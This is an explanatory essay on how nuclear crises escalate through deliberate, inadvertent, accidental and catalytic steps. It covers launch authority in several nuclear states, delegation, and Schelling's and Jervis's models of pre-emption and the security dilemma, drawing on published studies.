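# Inadvertent escalation in nuclear crises, the speed of public information, and the comparison with decisive AI capability

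## What is inadvertent escalation?

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side deliberately takes a step that the other side finds more serious than expected, and the conflict worsens as a result. For example, a government may move troops, bomb a radar station or hold a military exercise, thinking the step ordinary, and meet a violent response because it crossed a line that mattered to its opponent. This can happen in any war, but it matters most between states with nuclear weapons, where a misjudged step could lead to the destruction of cities that no leader intended.

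The usual setting is a nuclear crisis, a confrontation between nuclear-armed states in which the chance of fighting rises sharply and leaders have little time to decide. The best-known case is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. The danger depends partly on the weapons, including who can fire them and how fast, and partly on what leaders know, or wrongly believe, about the other side during the crisis. Scholars disagree about how great the danger is, and Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Wars are not accidents*, is among the sceptics.

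### Deterrence and the ability to strike back

Nuclear-armed states try to prevent attack mainly through deterrence, which means using threats to keep an opponent from doing something. Stimson's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, distinguishes two kinds. Deterrence by punishment threatens damaging retaliation, while deterrence by denial convinces the opponent that its attack would fail, for instance because air defences would shoot down its aircraft. Both depend on the opponent weighing its options, so it has to see that it has a choice and believe the threat.

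A threat of nuclear retaliation is credible only if the weapons needed to carry it out would survive an attack. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Missile submarines are the standard way to provide it because they are hard to find at sea. When both sides have this capability, neither can prevent retaliation by striking first, and either can wait without losing its ability to respond. Neither side therefore gains by striking first, even when both expect war, a condition strategists call crisis stability.

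A state with a few exposed nuclear missiles has a motive to fire them before it loses them, and its stronger rival has a motive to destroy them on the ground. Secure forces can also become exposed during a war. In the 1980s, the political scientist Barry Posen warned that conventional fighting alone might cause this without anyone intending it.

There is a long-running dispute over whether a stable nuclear balance makes for peace in general. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of recent books on the subject, summarises the theory of the nuclear revolution as holding that mutual deterrence reduces both the pressure to compete and the likelihood of war. The strategist Glenn Snyder argued that the more firmly two states rule out nuclear war, the freer each may feel to start smaller fights, an idea known as the stability-instability paradox. The answer depends on whether leaders believe that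 a small war will stay small. Those who fear losing control have a reason to avoid any fighting at all, which is why *Just Like Yesterday* treats the danger of inadvertent escalation as a restraint on war. Anything that makes leaders more confident of their control may therefore also make them bolder.

### Thresholds

*Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force, gives the standard account of escalation. Air Force planners had watched a 2004 war game run out of control, which surprised everyone in the room. The study defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant, so an increase in violence is not enough by itself. In the Second World War, American submarines cut off Japan's merchant trade so gradually that no single sinking crossed such a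 threshold. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima did, although the firebombing of Tokyo five months earlier had killed more people.

Thresholds therefore exist in people's minds, and two sides may not share them. During NATO's air campaign in Bosnia in 1995, planners chose cruise missiles for one target for purely practical reasons, but Serb leaders saw the use of a new weapon as a major escalation. Some thresholds do not exist until somebody crosses them. Morgan and colleagues note that American officials could not say in advance how their own government would react to the destruction of its satellites. For this reason, they distrust the popular image of an escalation ladder, which a state climbs rung by rung and cannot climb by accident. They prefer the image of climbers crossing a steep mountainside, who may choose to descend a little but can also fall a long way by mistake.

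### Four ways for a conflict to escalate

Morgan and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms of escalation. In deliberate escalation, a state knowingly crosses a threshold to gain an advantage or avoid defeat, as Germany did with unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War.

In inadvertent escalation, the act is intentional, but the actor does not foresee how the opponent will take it. In 1950, United Nations forces led by the United States drove the North Korean invaders out of South Korea and then pushed north. Washington considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China then sent in its army, and the war went on for more than two years.

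Accidental escalation starts with an event that leaders did not order, such as a technical failure, a misidentified target or an unauthorised act. On 24 August 1940, for example, a few German bombers hit London by mistake. British bombers raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities systematically.

Lin (2012), in *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace*, adds catalytic escalation, in which a third party provokes two others into conflict. In his example, C attacks A in a way that seems to come from B. A retaliates against B, which believes the attack was unprovoked. Acton, in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, warns that a state in a two-sided confrontation could blame its opponent for an outsider's cyber operation, whether or not the outsider meant to provoke a conflict.

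A hypothetical incident shows how similar the four may look to the country facing them. Two nuclear-armed rivals, Red and Blue, are in a dispute over some islands. Red's radar shows six Blue warships, with submarine-hunting helicopters, spread across the channel that Red's missile submarines use to leave port. Those submarines are Red's second-strike capability.

Suppose Blue's president sent the ships there as a threat, to show Red what it stands to lose if it does not give way over the islands. That would be deliberate escalation, because the president meant to alarm Red.

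Suppose instead that Blue's navy trains every spring and chose these waters because the depth suits its sonar. Nobody in Blue's capital considered the nearby submarine base. Red's admirals see submarine-hunting forces outside the base and conclude that an attack is near. The escalation is inadvertent because Blue meant to hold the exercise but didn't mean Red to see it as a sign of attack.

The escalation would be accidental if Blue had ordered the exercise 200 kilometres away and a navigation error during the night had brought the ships to the channel. Blue's leaders would then have intended neither the alarm nor the presence of the ships.

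The last version is an example of catalytic escalation. A third state, Green, would profit from a war between Red and Blue, so it feeds false ship positions into Red's tracking system. There are no ships, but Red puts its forces on alert, and Blue, which has done nothing, sees a rival preparing for war without cause.

In every version, Red may well choose to send its submarines to sea and ready its missiles. A conflict can thus begin with a mistake and continue through deliberate steps, each reasonable given the evidence available to the side that took it. Morgan and colleagues stress that real conflicts often mix the mechanisms in this way.

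### Why threats do not prevent a mistake

A threat gives a decision-maker a reason not to choose a particular option. Blue's president can weigh a threat before ordering a show of force, but the officers who planned the spring exercise could not, because they didn't consider that it might alarm Red. Morgan and colleagues argue that the other side must be informed before frightening it can do any good. Red could tell Blue that it regards submarine hunters in the channel as preparation for an attack. Blue could announce its exercises in advance and have its intelligence officers study what Red fears before the navy picks a training ground.

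A warning can both inform and threaten. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the United States warned Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, against using chemical weapons, telling him where the line was and what might follow if he crossed it. Threats can help prevent inadvertent escalation through the information they contain. Once Blue knows about the channel, going there becomes a choice, and ordinary deterrence can apply.

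Passing on that information is difficult. In 1950 Beijing tried to signal that it would enter the Korean War, but it was too subtle and did not realise that Washington had missed the message. Sharing the information can also reveal a weakness. If Red explains why the channel matters so much, it admits that Blue could trap its submarines in port. In the 1980s an American scholar could write openly that a conventional war might expose the Soviet Union to a nuclear first strike, but Morgan and colleagues observe that Soviet leaders could never have said so.

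Accidents call for different measures: reliable equipment, training, clear rules about when forces may fire, and firm command. These make accidents less likely but don't eliminate them. Accidents are also more likely when forces must be ready to react immediately, which is partly why Washington and Moscow lowered the routine alert levels of their nuclear forces after the Cold War. Red gains nothing by threatening Blue in response to a faked attack, and it cannot threaten Green until it knows that Green was responsible. Lin thinks investigators can sometimes identify the culprit by combining technical traces with other intelligence, but pressure to respond quickly cuts the inquiry short and makes a wrong answer more likely. For cyber operations, Acton recommends that each state restrain itself unilaterally and that states agree on norms of behaviour.

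These remedies can work against one another. If Red declares that it will sink any warship within 50 kilometres of its base, Blue's president may hesitate to order a show of force, but the navigator's error now starts a battle. Reassurance is also risky, because an opponent who takes it as a sign of reluctance to fight may press harder.

### Which crises could become nuclear by mistake

The risk of inadvertent escalation varies between nuclear crises. In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, Bell and Macdonald (2019) sort crises by two variables. One is the strength of the incentive to use nuclear weapons first. This incentive is strong when one side's arsenal may not survive an attack, or when a state plans to use nuclear weapons early to make up for a weaker army, provided that leaders see an advantage in going first.

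The other variable is controllability, meaning how far leaders decide each step of escalation themselves. It is higher when leaders have firm command over the weapons, both sides understand the red lines, nuclear forces are far from the conventional fighting, and communication channels are dependable. Leaders in full control could still choose nuclear war. Combining the two variables gives four models.

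| Model | Incentive to go first | Controllability | Likeliest route to nuclear use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | High | High | Deliberate first use | Kargil War between India and Pakistan, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | Low | Low | Uncontrolled escalation | Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 |
| Stability-instability | Low | High | Neither route likely | Doklam border standoff between India and China, 2017 |
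| Firestorm | High | Low | Either route | A possible crisis between the United States and North Korea |

Inadvertent nuclear war can arise in the two models with low controllability. In a brinkmanship crisis it is almost the only kind of nuclear war to fear, since neither side has a good reason to fire first. The economist Thomas Schelling saw that leaders can use this danger to bargain. They cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war, but they can take steps that raise the risk of one and wait to see who backs down. A firestorm crisis adds the temptation to strike first, and Bell and Macdonald judge it the most dangerous of the four. Their term "uncontrolled escalation" covers both inadvertent and accidental steps.

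In the other two models, a nuclear mistake is unlikely but still possible. In the Kargil War, which began when Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir, Bell and Macdonald find high controllability overall, although Pakistan's practice of delegating authority over its weapons suggested less control. Much of the control came from India's restraint. Its government forbade its forces to cross the line, even though this meant heavier casualties, and so kept the fighting away from Pakistan's nuclear forces. A crisis's classification depends on how its participants are conducting it, so it can change as they act differently. If India had opened a second front, the Kargil crisis could have become much less controllable within days.

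### When analysts cannot tell

The categories depend on what people intended and believed, and the evidence for that is often poor. Historians know that neither commander ordered the first shot at Lexington in 1775, which opened the American Revolutionary War, but they still do not know who fired it. Scholars long held that China entered the Korean War because United Nations forces were nearing its border at the Yalu River, but Chinese records later suggested that the threshold had been the 38th parallel, much further south. A state may also hide its intentions. The strategist Herman Kahn imagined a government that fires a nuclear weapon deliberately and lets others believe it was an accident.

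Experts disagree even about well-documented cases such as the Cuban missile crisis. *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (Green, Long and colleagues, 2019) is an exchange of letters in which Green and Long 
dispute the case with Bell and Macdonald. In 1961 the US military chiefs had told President Kennedy that some Soviet weapons would reach the United States even if America struck first. Bell and Macdonald take this as a sign that the United States had little to gain from striking first. Green and Long see the same briefing as evidence of American superiority, because the Soviet Union faced far worse destruction whoever began. They also cite other analyses, according to which a surprise attack would probably have destroyed most of the Soviet weapons able to reach America.

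If Green and Long are right, the Cuban crisis fits the brinkmanship model less well and the firestorm model better, and deliberate nuclear war was a more serious possibility in 1962 than the usual account allows. Bell and Macdonald have better evidence of what Kennedy thought during the crisis, when he doubted that nuclear superiority made any difference. But as they concede, documents cannot settle part of the disagreement, which is about how much damage a first strike must prevent before it counts as tempting. Green and Long suspect that analysts often resolve such ambiguities in favour of the theory they already hold.

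Participants are no more reliable. McClafferty's *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (2026) classifies that conflict as mainly deliberate escalation, but the Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials she interviewed disagreed about which event started it.

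## How does a weapon that one order can release change a crisis?

Single-action capability is the power of one decision-maker to cause irreversible catastrophic harm with one order or act. The president of the United States has this power through nuclear weapons. Only the president may order their use, and may do so even if every adviser objects. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces this rule to a 1948 National Security Council paper. The Defense Department restated the rule in 2024.

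The rule began partly as a way for President Truman to keep the bomb from generals who might use it too readily. Before weapons had locks, he could do that only by reserving the decision for himself. During the Cold War, the rule also came to serve a second purpose, which was to let the president decide quickly. But a president who must decide within minutes has little time to discover a mistake or hear about one from others.

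### From a warning to a launch

The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes situations in which the military wakes the president from those in which the president wakes the military. The launch system's designers had the first in mind. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, described what would happen after a Russian missile launch.

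| Minutes after Russian launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the rockets |
| 4 | Early-warning teams report how confident they are that the threat is real |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options |
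| 10–17 | The president deliberates while ground radars track the missiles |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives the order to the Pentagon war room, which checks the president's identity |
| 18–20 | The war room sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |
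| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire |

On this timetable, the president has about seven minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) estimates under ten minutes, and adds that missiles from submarines near the coast might arrive in half the time of missiles from Russia. The first warheads could then land while the president was still deciding.

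The president need not consult anyone. About a dozen senior officials join the conference if they reach a telephone in time, and according to Blair they only listen unless the president asks for their views. Accounts differ on whether the order passes through the secretary of defense. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), a comparison of all nine nuclear-armed states, cites a Pentagon official who told the Senate that it does, and William Perry, a former secretary, who says that it can go straight to the commanders. Neither account gives the secretary a veto.

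A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase, the "football", which holds a menu of prepared strikes. The president also has a card, the "biscuit", with a code that changes daily and proves the president's identity but does not unlock the weapons. The codes that do are in the launch order, a message of about 150 characters. Nobody can recall the missiles after launch.

The main reason for haste is to fire the land-based missiles before they are destroyed, since Russia knows where their silos are. The submarines fire after the first Russian warheads have landed, so their missiles would survive a slower decision. The other reason is that an attack might destroy the means of sending any order. Firing after sensors report an attack but before its warheads land is known as launch on warning, though American officials usually call it launch under attack.

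The president can launch on warning of an attack or wait. Perry and his co-author Tom Collina think the arrangement pushes presidents towards launching, because waiting means losing the silos if the attack is real, and that a false alarm could therefore start a war. The Congressional Research Service also reports the opposite view, that a president and advisers would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack, and that having both a fast and a slow response strengthens deterrence.

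### When the president wakes the military

If no missiles are coming and the president telephones the Pentagon to order a strike, the steps are much the same, but there is no deadline. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers would ask why the president was calling and would bring in senior advisers. Officers must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. A lawful strike must be necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians, and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to its purpose. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead more often to discussion and a changed order than to refusal.

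The legal check is weakest when fighting has already begun. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Knight-Boyle that a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could count as proportionate if planners could show it would save 170 million Americans. In peacetime nobody could make that case for a sudden order, but in a war with Russia somebody might. Weaver is not much worried about a president who goes mad on an ordinary day, but he sees much less protection against one who behaves erratically in a war.

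Officials have sometimes improvised safeguards. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to check any nuclear order with him or with the secretary of state. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked officers to call him if such an order came. Neither man had the authority to stop a launch, and Knight-Boyle points out that their subordinates would not have had to do as the two men asked.

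Presidents' record is more reassuring. *A Sobering Duty*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS of how each president dealt with this power, finds that most were horrified by the war plans and tried to avoid nuclear use, although many made nuclear threats. But that record covers only the presidents so far. During the war with Iran, Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that President Trump shows many of the psychological traits that could lead to an unwise nuclear strike.

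### Is there really one button?

Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the authority to order a launch from the ability to carry it out. "One button" describes the American president's authority fairly well, but the president cannot fire a nuclear weapon alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that about 250 ground, air and space systems support the command network. Firing a submarine's missiles takes at least four officers.

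A launch requires many people, but not all of them can stop it by refusing. Land-based missiles are organised in squadrons of 50, with five crews of two officers each. The crews "vote" by turning their keys together, and two crews are enough to launch the missiles. Knight-Boyle notes that six of the ten officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch. Lewis and Tertrais add that in some circumstances a single crew can launch all 50. The crews also have little basis for refusing, because they sit underground, do not know why the order came, and presume that an authentic order is legal. Effective refusal therefore depends on a few senior officers at the command centre and at Strategic Command, who would have to act before the message went out.

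In Russia the decision also belongs to the president, but he may need the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, who prepare the authorisation with him. The president and the minister each have a communications briefcase, the *Cheget*, and the chief probably has one too. The General Staff holds the launch codes. Lewis and Tertrais could not establish whether the minister or the chief can block an order, and much of what outsiders know about the system dates from the 1990s and early 2000s.

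India has a Political Council of senior ministers for nuclear decisions, but a 2017 military doctrine leaves the final decision to the prime minister alone. Lewis and Tertrais think a launch order would probably go directly to the Strategic Forces Command, which reports to the prime minister. The national security adviser may have to authenticate the order, and the political scientist Vipin Narang suggests that the prime minister may be unable to release weapons without that official. Civilian agencies used to keep the warheads apart from the forces that would fire them. If the 2017 doctrine is accurate, the military now controls both.

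Pakistan recently changed its nuclear command arrangements. In 2019 Lewis and Tertrais described a National Command Authority of five ministers and four senior officers, chaired by the prime minister, that sought consensus but could decide by majority. In November 2025 a constitutional amendment made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, Chief of Defence Forces as well. He gains full command of the division that manages the nuclear stockpile, according to Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025). The *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (The Gazette of Pakistan, 2025) adds a Commander of the National Strategic Command, an army general whom the prime minister appoints on the army chief's recommendation. In August 2026 the National Assembly passed matching changes to the law governing the command authority, according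 to *NA passes National Command Authority, Defence Forces of Pakistan bills* (2026) from APP, the state news agency.

A commentator in Asia Times describes all this as organisational housekeeping that leaves civilians in charge. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi still described the prime minister as the authority's chair that August. This fits Chatham House's account if civilians have kept legal authority while practical control of the weapons has moved towards one officer. In a crisis, India would have to guess whether legal authority or practical control mattered more.

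### Always and never

Every nuclear-armed state wants its weapons to work whenever its leader orders a launch, and never otherwise. Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma, because measures that serve one aim tend to harm the other. A lock that stops a rogue officer also stops a loyal one who hasn't received the code. According to Lewis and Tertrais, Strategic Air Command and President Eisenhower leaned towards "always" in the early American debates, while President Kennedy and his civilian advisers leaned towards "never". The balance also differs within a single arsenal. The United States did not finish fitting its submarine missiles with locks that need an outside code until 1997.

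Safeguards can also fail in ways their designers did not expect. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that backup systems make a complex organisation harder to understand and can cause accidents of their own. Strategic Command, for example, can retransmit launch orders if the Pentagon's message fails to get through. According to Blair, it mistakenly sent out a practice order as a real one during an exercise. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, draws on Sagan to argue that accidents are more likely during a crisis, and more likely to escalate if they happen then. Governments also move towards "always" during a crisis, by raising alert levels and loosening controls.

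### Delegation and the "dead hand"

If only one person can order retaliation, an enemy may hope to prevent it by killing that person. Strategists call this decapitation. A state that fears decapitation can name successors, let commanders fire on their own authority, or arrange for retaliation to follow if the leadership disappears.

The United States tried all three. In 1956 Eisenhower first allowed air-defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers over American territory. By 1959 certain commanders could answer a major attack with nuclear weapons if they had no time or no way to reach the president. Eisenhower worried about the latitude this gave them, and so did Kennedy's staff. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned that a commander facing "a substantial Russian military action" could start a thermonuclear war if he could not reach the president.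 The Russian action did not have to be nuclear, so a conventional clash during a communications failure might have been enough.

Until 1968, standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, regardless of which country had attacked. President Johnson's advisers unanimously urged him to revise the orders, and he changed them so that the United States would answer a conventional attack only with conventional forces. Later presidents withdrew the remaining delegations, the last in 1992. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually concluded the risks of delegation outweighed the benefits. Better warning and communications also made delegation less necessary, so a state with a new arsenal and poor communications may face the choice Eisenhower faced.

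The Soviet answer was Perimetr, which many writers call the "dead hand". Lewis and Tertrais reserve that name for a fully automatic version that Soviet planners imagined in the 1980s but never built. Perimetr still depends on people. Once someone has activated it, officers on duty can launch rockets that broadcast the order to the missile forces, but only if nuclear explosions have occurred on Russian territory and contact with the political and military leadership has failed.

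A system of this kind can calm a crisis, because leaders who trust it can wait out an uncertain warning, knowing that retaliation will follow even if they die. But it also removes their last chance to decide against retaliation, and a disaster that nobody intended may trigger it. It discourages a decapitation strike only if the enemy knows about it. North Korea made its intention public in a September 2022 law that provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system.

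### The arithmetic of several holders

Each additional person or state able to release nuclear weapons adds to the total risk. Let *n* be the number of holders and *p* the chance that any one of them wrongly releases a weapon in a given year. One holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*. If the holders are independent, all of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the yearly risk is

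1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With nine nuclear-armed states and a *p* of 0.1%, the risk is about 0.9% a year. Over fifty years the exponent is 9 × 50 = 450 and the risk is about 36%, compared with about 5% for a single holder. The 0.1% is illustrative, because nobody has measured the true figure. Bunn makes the same basic point about nuclear war in general, that even a one-in-a-thousand chance each year adds up over the long term.

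Rivals watch one another, so it is a poor assumption that their risks are independent. If one state's launch provokes another's, releases cluster. In the extreme case, all nine states release weapons in the same year or none does. The yearly risk then falls from 0.9% to 0.1%, but any year with a release has nine. The formula counts only years with at least one release, so it treats a single stray missile and a general war as the same event. It also spreads the danger evenly over time. A real *p* is probably tiny in most years and far higher during a few weeks of crisis, when one side's alert also raises the other's *p*. An estimate based on calm years would therefore be too low.

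Delegation raises *n* inside a single state, and it causes trouble even when every holder is careful and well-meaning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who share a goal, each of whom can take some action alone and estimates, with some error, whether it would do good. The action goes ahead if even one of them thinks it worthwhile, so the decision falls to whoever most overestimates its value.

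Suppose a nuclear strike would be a disaster, and each of five commanders has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it necessary. If only one of them has authority, the chance of a strike is 16%. If any of the five can order a strike alone, and they judge independently, the chance is 1 − 0.84^5, or about 58%. The paper's remedy is for each person to give weight to the others' restraint, or for the group to decide together. A majority vote among the five would cut the chance to about 3%.

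The model assumes a shared goal, so it fits the commanders of one army, or allied governments, better than it fits India and Pakistan. It also applies to other technologies that several well-meaning actors could each use alone, possibly including advanced AI. Requiring everyone to agree reverses the bias, because the most pessimistic member may then block a justified action.

### Proposals to slow the decision

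Critics of requiring a second official to approve nuclear launches fear that the United States might be unable to answer an attack if that official is dead, unreachable or unconvinced. Knight-Boyle adds that the secretary of defense, the usual candidate for the role, may not be an effective check because the president appoints the secretary, and that giving an unelected official a veto over the commander-in-chief may be unconstitutional.

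Bills before Congress in 2025 avoided part of this problem by covering only first strikes. A bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require Congress to approve a first strike. Representative Scott Peters's bill would require the secretary of defense to certify to Congress that the order is valid and legal. Neither bill would delay retaliation for a nuclear attack that had plainly begun. The difficulty comes when an enemy seems about to fire and officials must argue over whether a strike now would count as a first strike or as defence. According to a CSIS brief, there is also a worry that added complexity could make American promises to allies less credible, since those promises include the possible first use of nuclear weapons.

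Other reformers would leave the president's authority alone but give the president more time. Perry and Collina propose ending launch on warning and taking land-based missiles off alert, so that they could not be launched within minutes of an order. They argue that retaliation must be certain to deter an attack but need not be immediate. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) proposes removing both first use and launch on warning from the president's options. He would also build a command system that could survive an attack, because the fear of losing that system is one reason for haste.

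Weaver gave Knight-Boyle two objections to taking missiles off alert. The first is that the guidance systems of current American missiles run continuously and often fail to restart after a shutdown, so nobody knows how many missiles would work again. The second is that if Russia and the United States both took their missiles off alert, a crisis would start a race to put them back. The side that finished first might be tempted to strike before the other caught up. Engineers could presumably design a new missile that tolerates being switched off, and the race would be less dangerous between states that both have a secure second-strike capability.

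Weaver instead proposes sending more submarines to sea and putting bombers on alert early in a crisis, so that losing the silos matters less. But an opponent could easily mistake these steps for preparations to attack. Feaver suggests missile defences that would let a president wait while interceptors stopped the incoming warheads. No existing system could stop a large Russian attack, and both Russia and China cite American defences as a reason for building new weapons.

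The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* describes limits on a first strike as possible and changes to the policy on retaliation as unlikely. The current administration is moving the other way. *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) published testimony from September 2026 in which Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of war, said that the Pentagon was increasing the nuclear options available to the president. Knight-Boyle concludes that presidential authority may be the best arrangement available while the weapons exist, and that only eliminating them would remove the risk.

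## Why might leaders who want peace strike first?

A leader who strongly prefers peace may still order a first strike if convinced that the rival is about to attack and that moving first would reduce the damage. This is a pre-emptive attack, whereas a preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Van Evera's *Military Power and the Causes of War* gives Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 and the early mobilisation steps of Russia and France in 1914 as examples of pre-emption. No nuclear-armed state has ever fired nuclear weapons at another, so the argument that nuclear crises carry the same danger rests on theory, earlier wars and crises that ended peacefully.

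### The burglar downstairs

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be glad for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

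A leader in this position has to compare the expected cost of striking with that of waiting. Let *q* be the leader's estimate of the chance that the rival is about to strike. Striking a rival who would have waited costs *F*. If both strike, the cost is *M*. Waiting and being struck first costs *B*, and peace costs nothing. The expected cost of striking is then *qM* + (1 − *q*)*F*, and that of waiting is *qB*. Striking looks better when

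*q* > *F* / (*F* + *B* − *M*).

*F* is the damage from attacking by mistake, and *B* − *M* is the extra damage from waiting by mistake. Schelling derived an equivalent condition. Some illustrative numbers show how much the threshold depends on the weapons.

| Forces | *F* | *M* | *B* | Threshold for *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable to a first strike | 20 | 50 | 100 | 20/70, about 29% |
| Able to retaliate after any attack | 95 | 98 | 100 | 95/97, about 98% |

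Suppose a leader puts the chance of attack at 40%. If the forces on both sides are vulnerable, the expected loss is 40 from waiting and 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 32 from striking. The leader does better to strike, even though the rival probably won't attack. If both sides can retaliate after any attack, the expected loss from waiting is still 40, but the expected loss from striking is about 96, because the rival's surviving weapons would do almost as much damage as an unprovoked attack.

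The calculation leaves out a lot. A leader who dreads killing millions of people for nothing will give *F* a higher value than the physical damage alone would, and CSIS found that most American presidents were horrified by the war plans. Raising *F* from 20 to 60 in the vulnerable case lifts the threshold to about 55%. Besides striking or waiting, leaders can also telephone the rival or scatter their bombers so that an attack would destroy fewer of them, although the rival may take the scattering as preparation for war.

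### How fear feeds on fear

Suppose that Red and Blue, the imaginary rivals in the island dispute, both have vulnerable forces and a threshold of 29%. Blue is confident that Red wants peace, but knows that Red will strike if Red's fear passes 29%. If Blue thinks there is a 30% chance that Red has become that frightened, then Blue's *q* is at least 30%, and striking has the lower expected loss. Red can guess that Blue is reasoning this way and become frightened too.

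Schelling expected such reasoning to raise the danger step by step, and was surprised that it did not in his first model. He gave each side a fixed chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and assumed that both sides knew both figures. If neither figure reaches the other side's threshold, both sides can see that neither has a reason to strike, and further layers of suspicion do not increase the danger. If either figure reaches the threshold, war is certain. With the numbers above, a 28% chance that Red attacks by mistake does not change Blue's decision. At 30%, Blue strikes, and Red, foreseeing this, strikes too.

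The gradual spiral returns when fear makes people more likely to shoot, as it might a nervous householder. Suppose each side has a 5% chance of attacking whatever the other does, and each percentage point in the other's chance of attacking adds half a point to its own. Red's 5% raises Blue's chance to 7.5%, which raises Red's to 8.75%, and both level off at 10%. If each point adds 0.9 of a point instead, both level off at 50%. If it adds a full point or more, the fear keeps growing until someone shoots.

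A government can act like the nervous householder even if everyone in it is calm. Schelling gave the example of a committee whose members have different thresholds, so that each increase in danger leads a few more members to vote for attack. He also described a warning system that may mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull. Without spending more on equipment, a government can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other. A government that grows more afraid of attack will therefore tend to act on weaker evidence, which raises the chance that it launches on a false alarm. Its rival is then in greater danger and has reason to act on weaker evidence too.

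Both sides would be safer if they agreed to demand stronger evidence before striking, but neither could check that the other had kept the agreement, because the standard depends on instructions to officers. Schelling looked for remedies the other side could see. A rich state might gain by paying to improve its rival's warning system, or by visibly giving up some of its ability to attack by surprise. He saw similar value in President Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" proposal for mutual aerial inspection, because it would let the Soviet Union see that no American attack was coming.

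Leaders can also try to lower a rival's *q* with words. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) reports that during the Cuban crisis the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev assured Kennedy that Moscow knew it could not attack the United States successfully. Washington therefore had no reason to strike first. Such a reassurance is easier to believe when the speaker's forces plainly cannot carry out the attack.

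### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. States judge one another partly by their weapons, so weapons bought for protection can look threatening. Jervis gives the example of Britain before the First World War, which needed a navy strong enough to protect its shipping, but that navy could also stop German trade and seize German colonies. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would expose Britain to conquest, while no British naval victory would bring an army nearer to Berlin. He was right about invasion, but the British often overlooked their power over Germany's trade.

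Jervis argues that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and the weapons for each look alike. A peaceful state then buys the same weapons as an aggressor and has the same reason to use them early. Europe in 1914 came close to this. Governments believed that the army that moved first could disrupt its enemy's mobilisation and gain a lead the enemy could not overcome. At sea, however, they knew that mines, submarines and coastal defences protected a fleet in harbour, so each navy prepared to defend itself. This difference within a single crisis is good evidence that governments rushed to act on land because they expected an advantage from moving first, not just out of hostility.

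Jervis concedes that the theory does not easily explain how the same powers, holding much the same beliefs, got through a series of crises before 1914 without war. The beliefs were also false. Trenches and machine guns gave the defender an enormous advantage, and armies that had understood this would have had no reason to hurry.

Missile submarines offered a way out of the dilemma when Jervis was writing. Land-based missiles could destroy either cities or other missiles, so a rival could not tell which purpose they served. Submarine missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they were little help in finding the other side's submarines. Each side could therefore build as many as it liked without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

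### Misreading a rival

The value of *q* is a belief, and in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) suggested several reasons it may be too high. Leaders tend to see other states as more hostile than they are, partly because some officials think it is their job to be suspicious and partly because assuming the worst feels safe.

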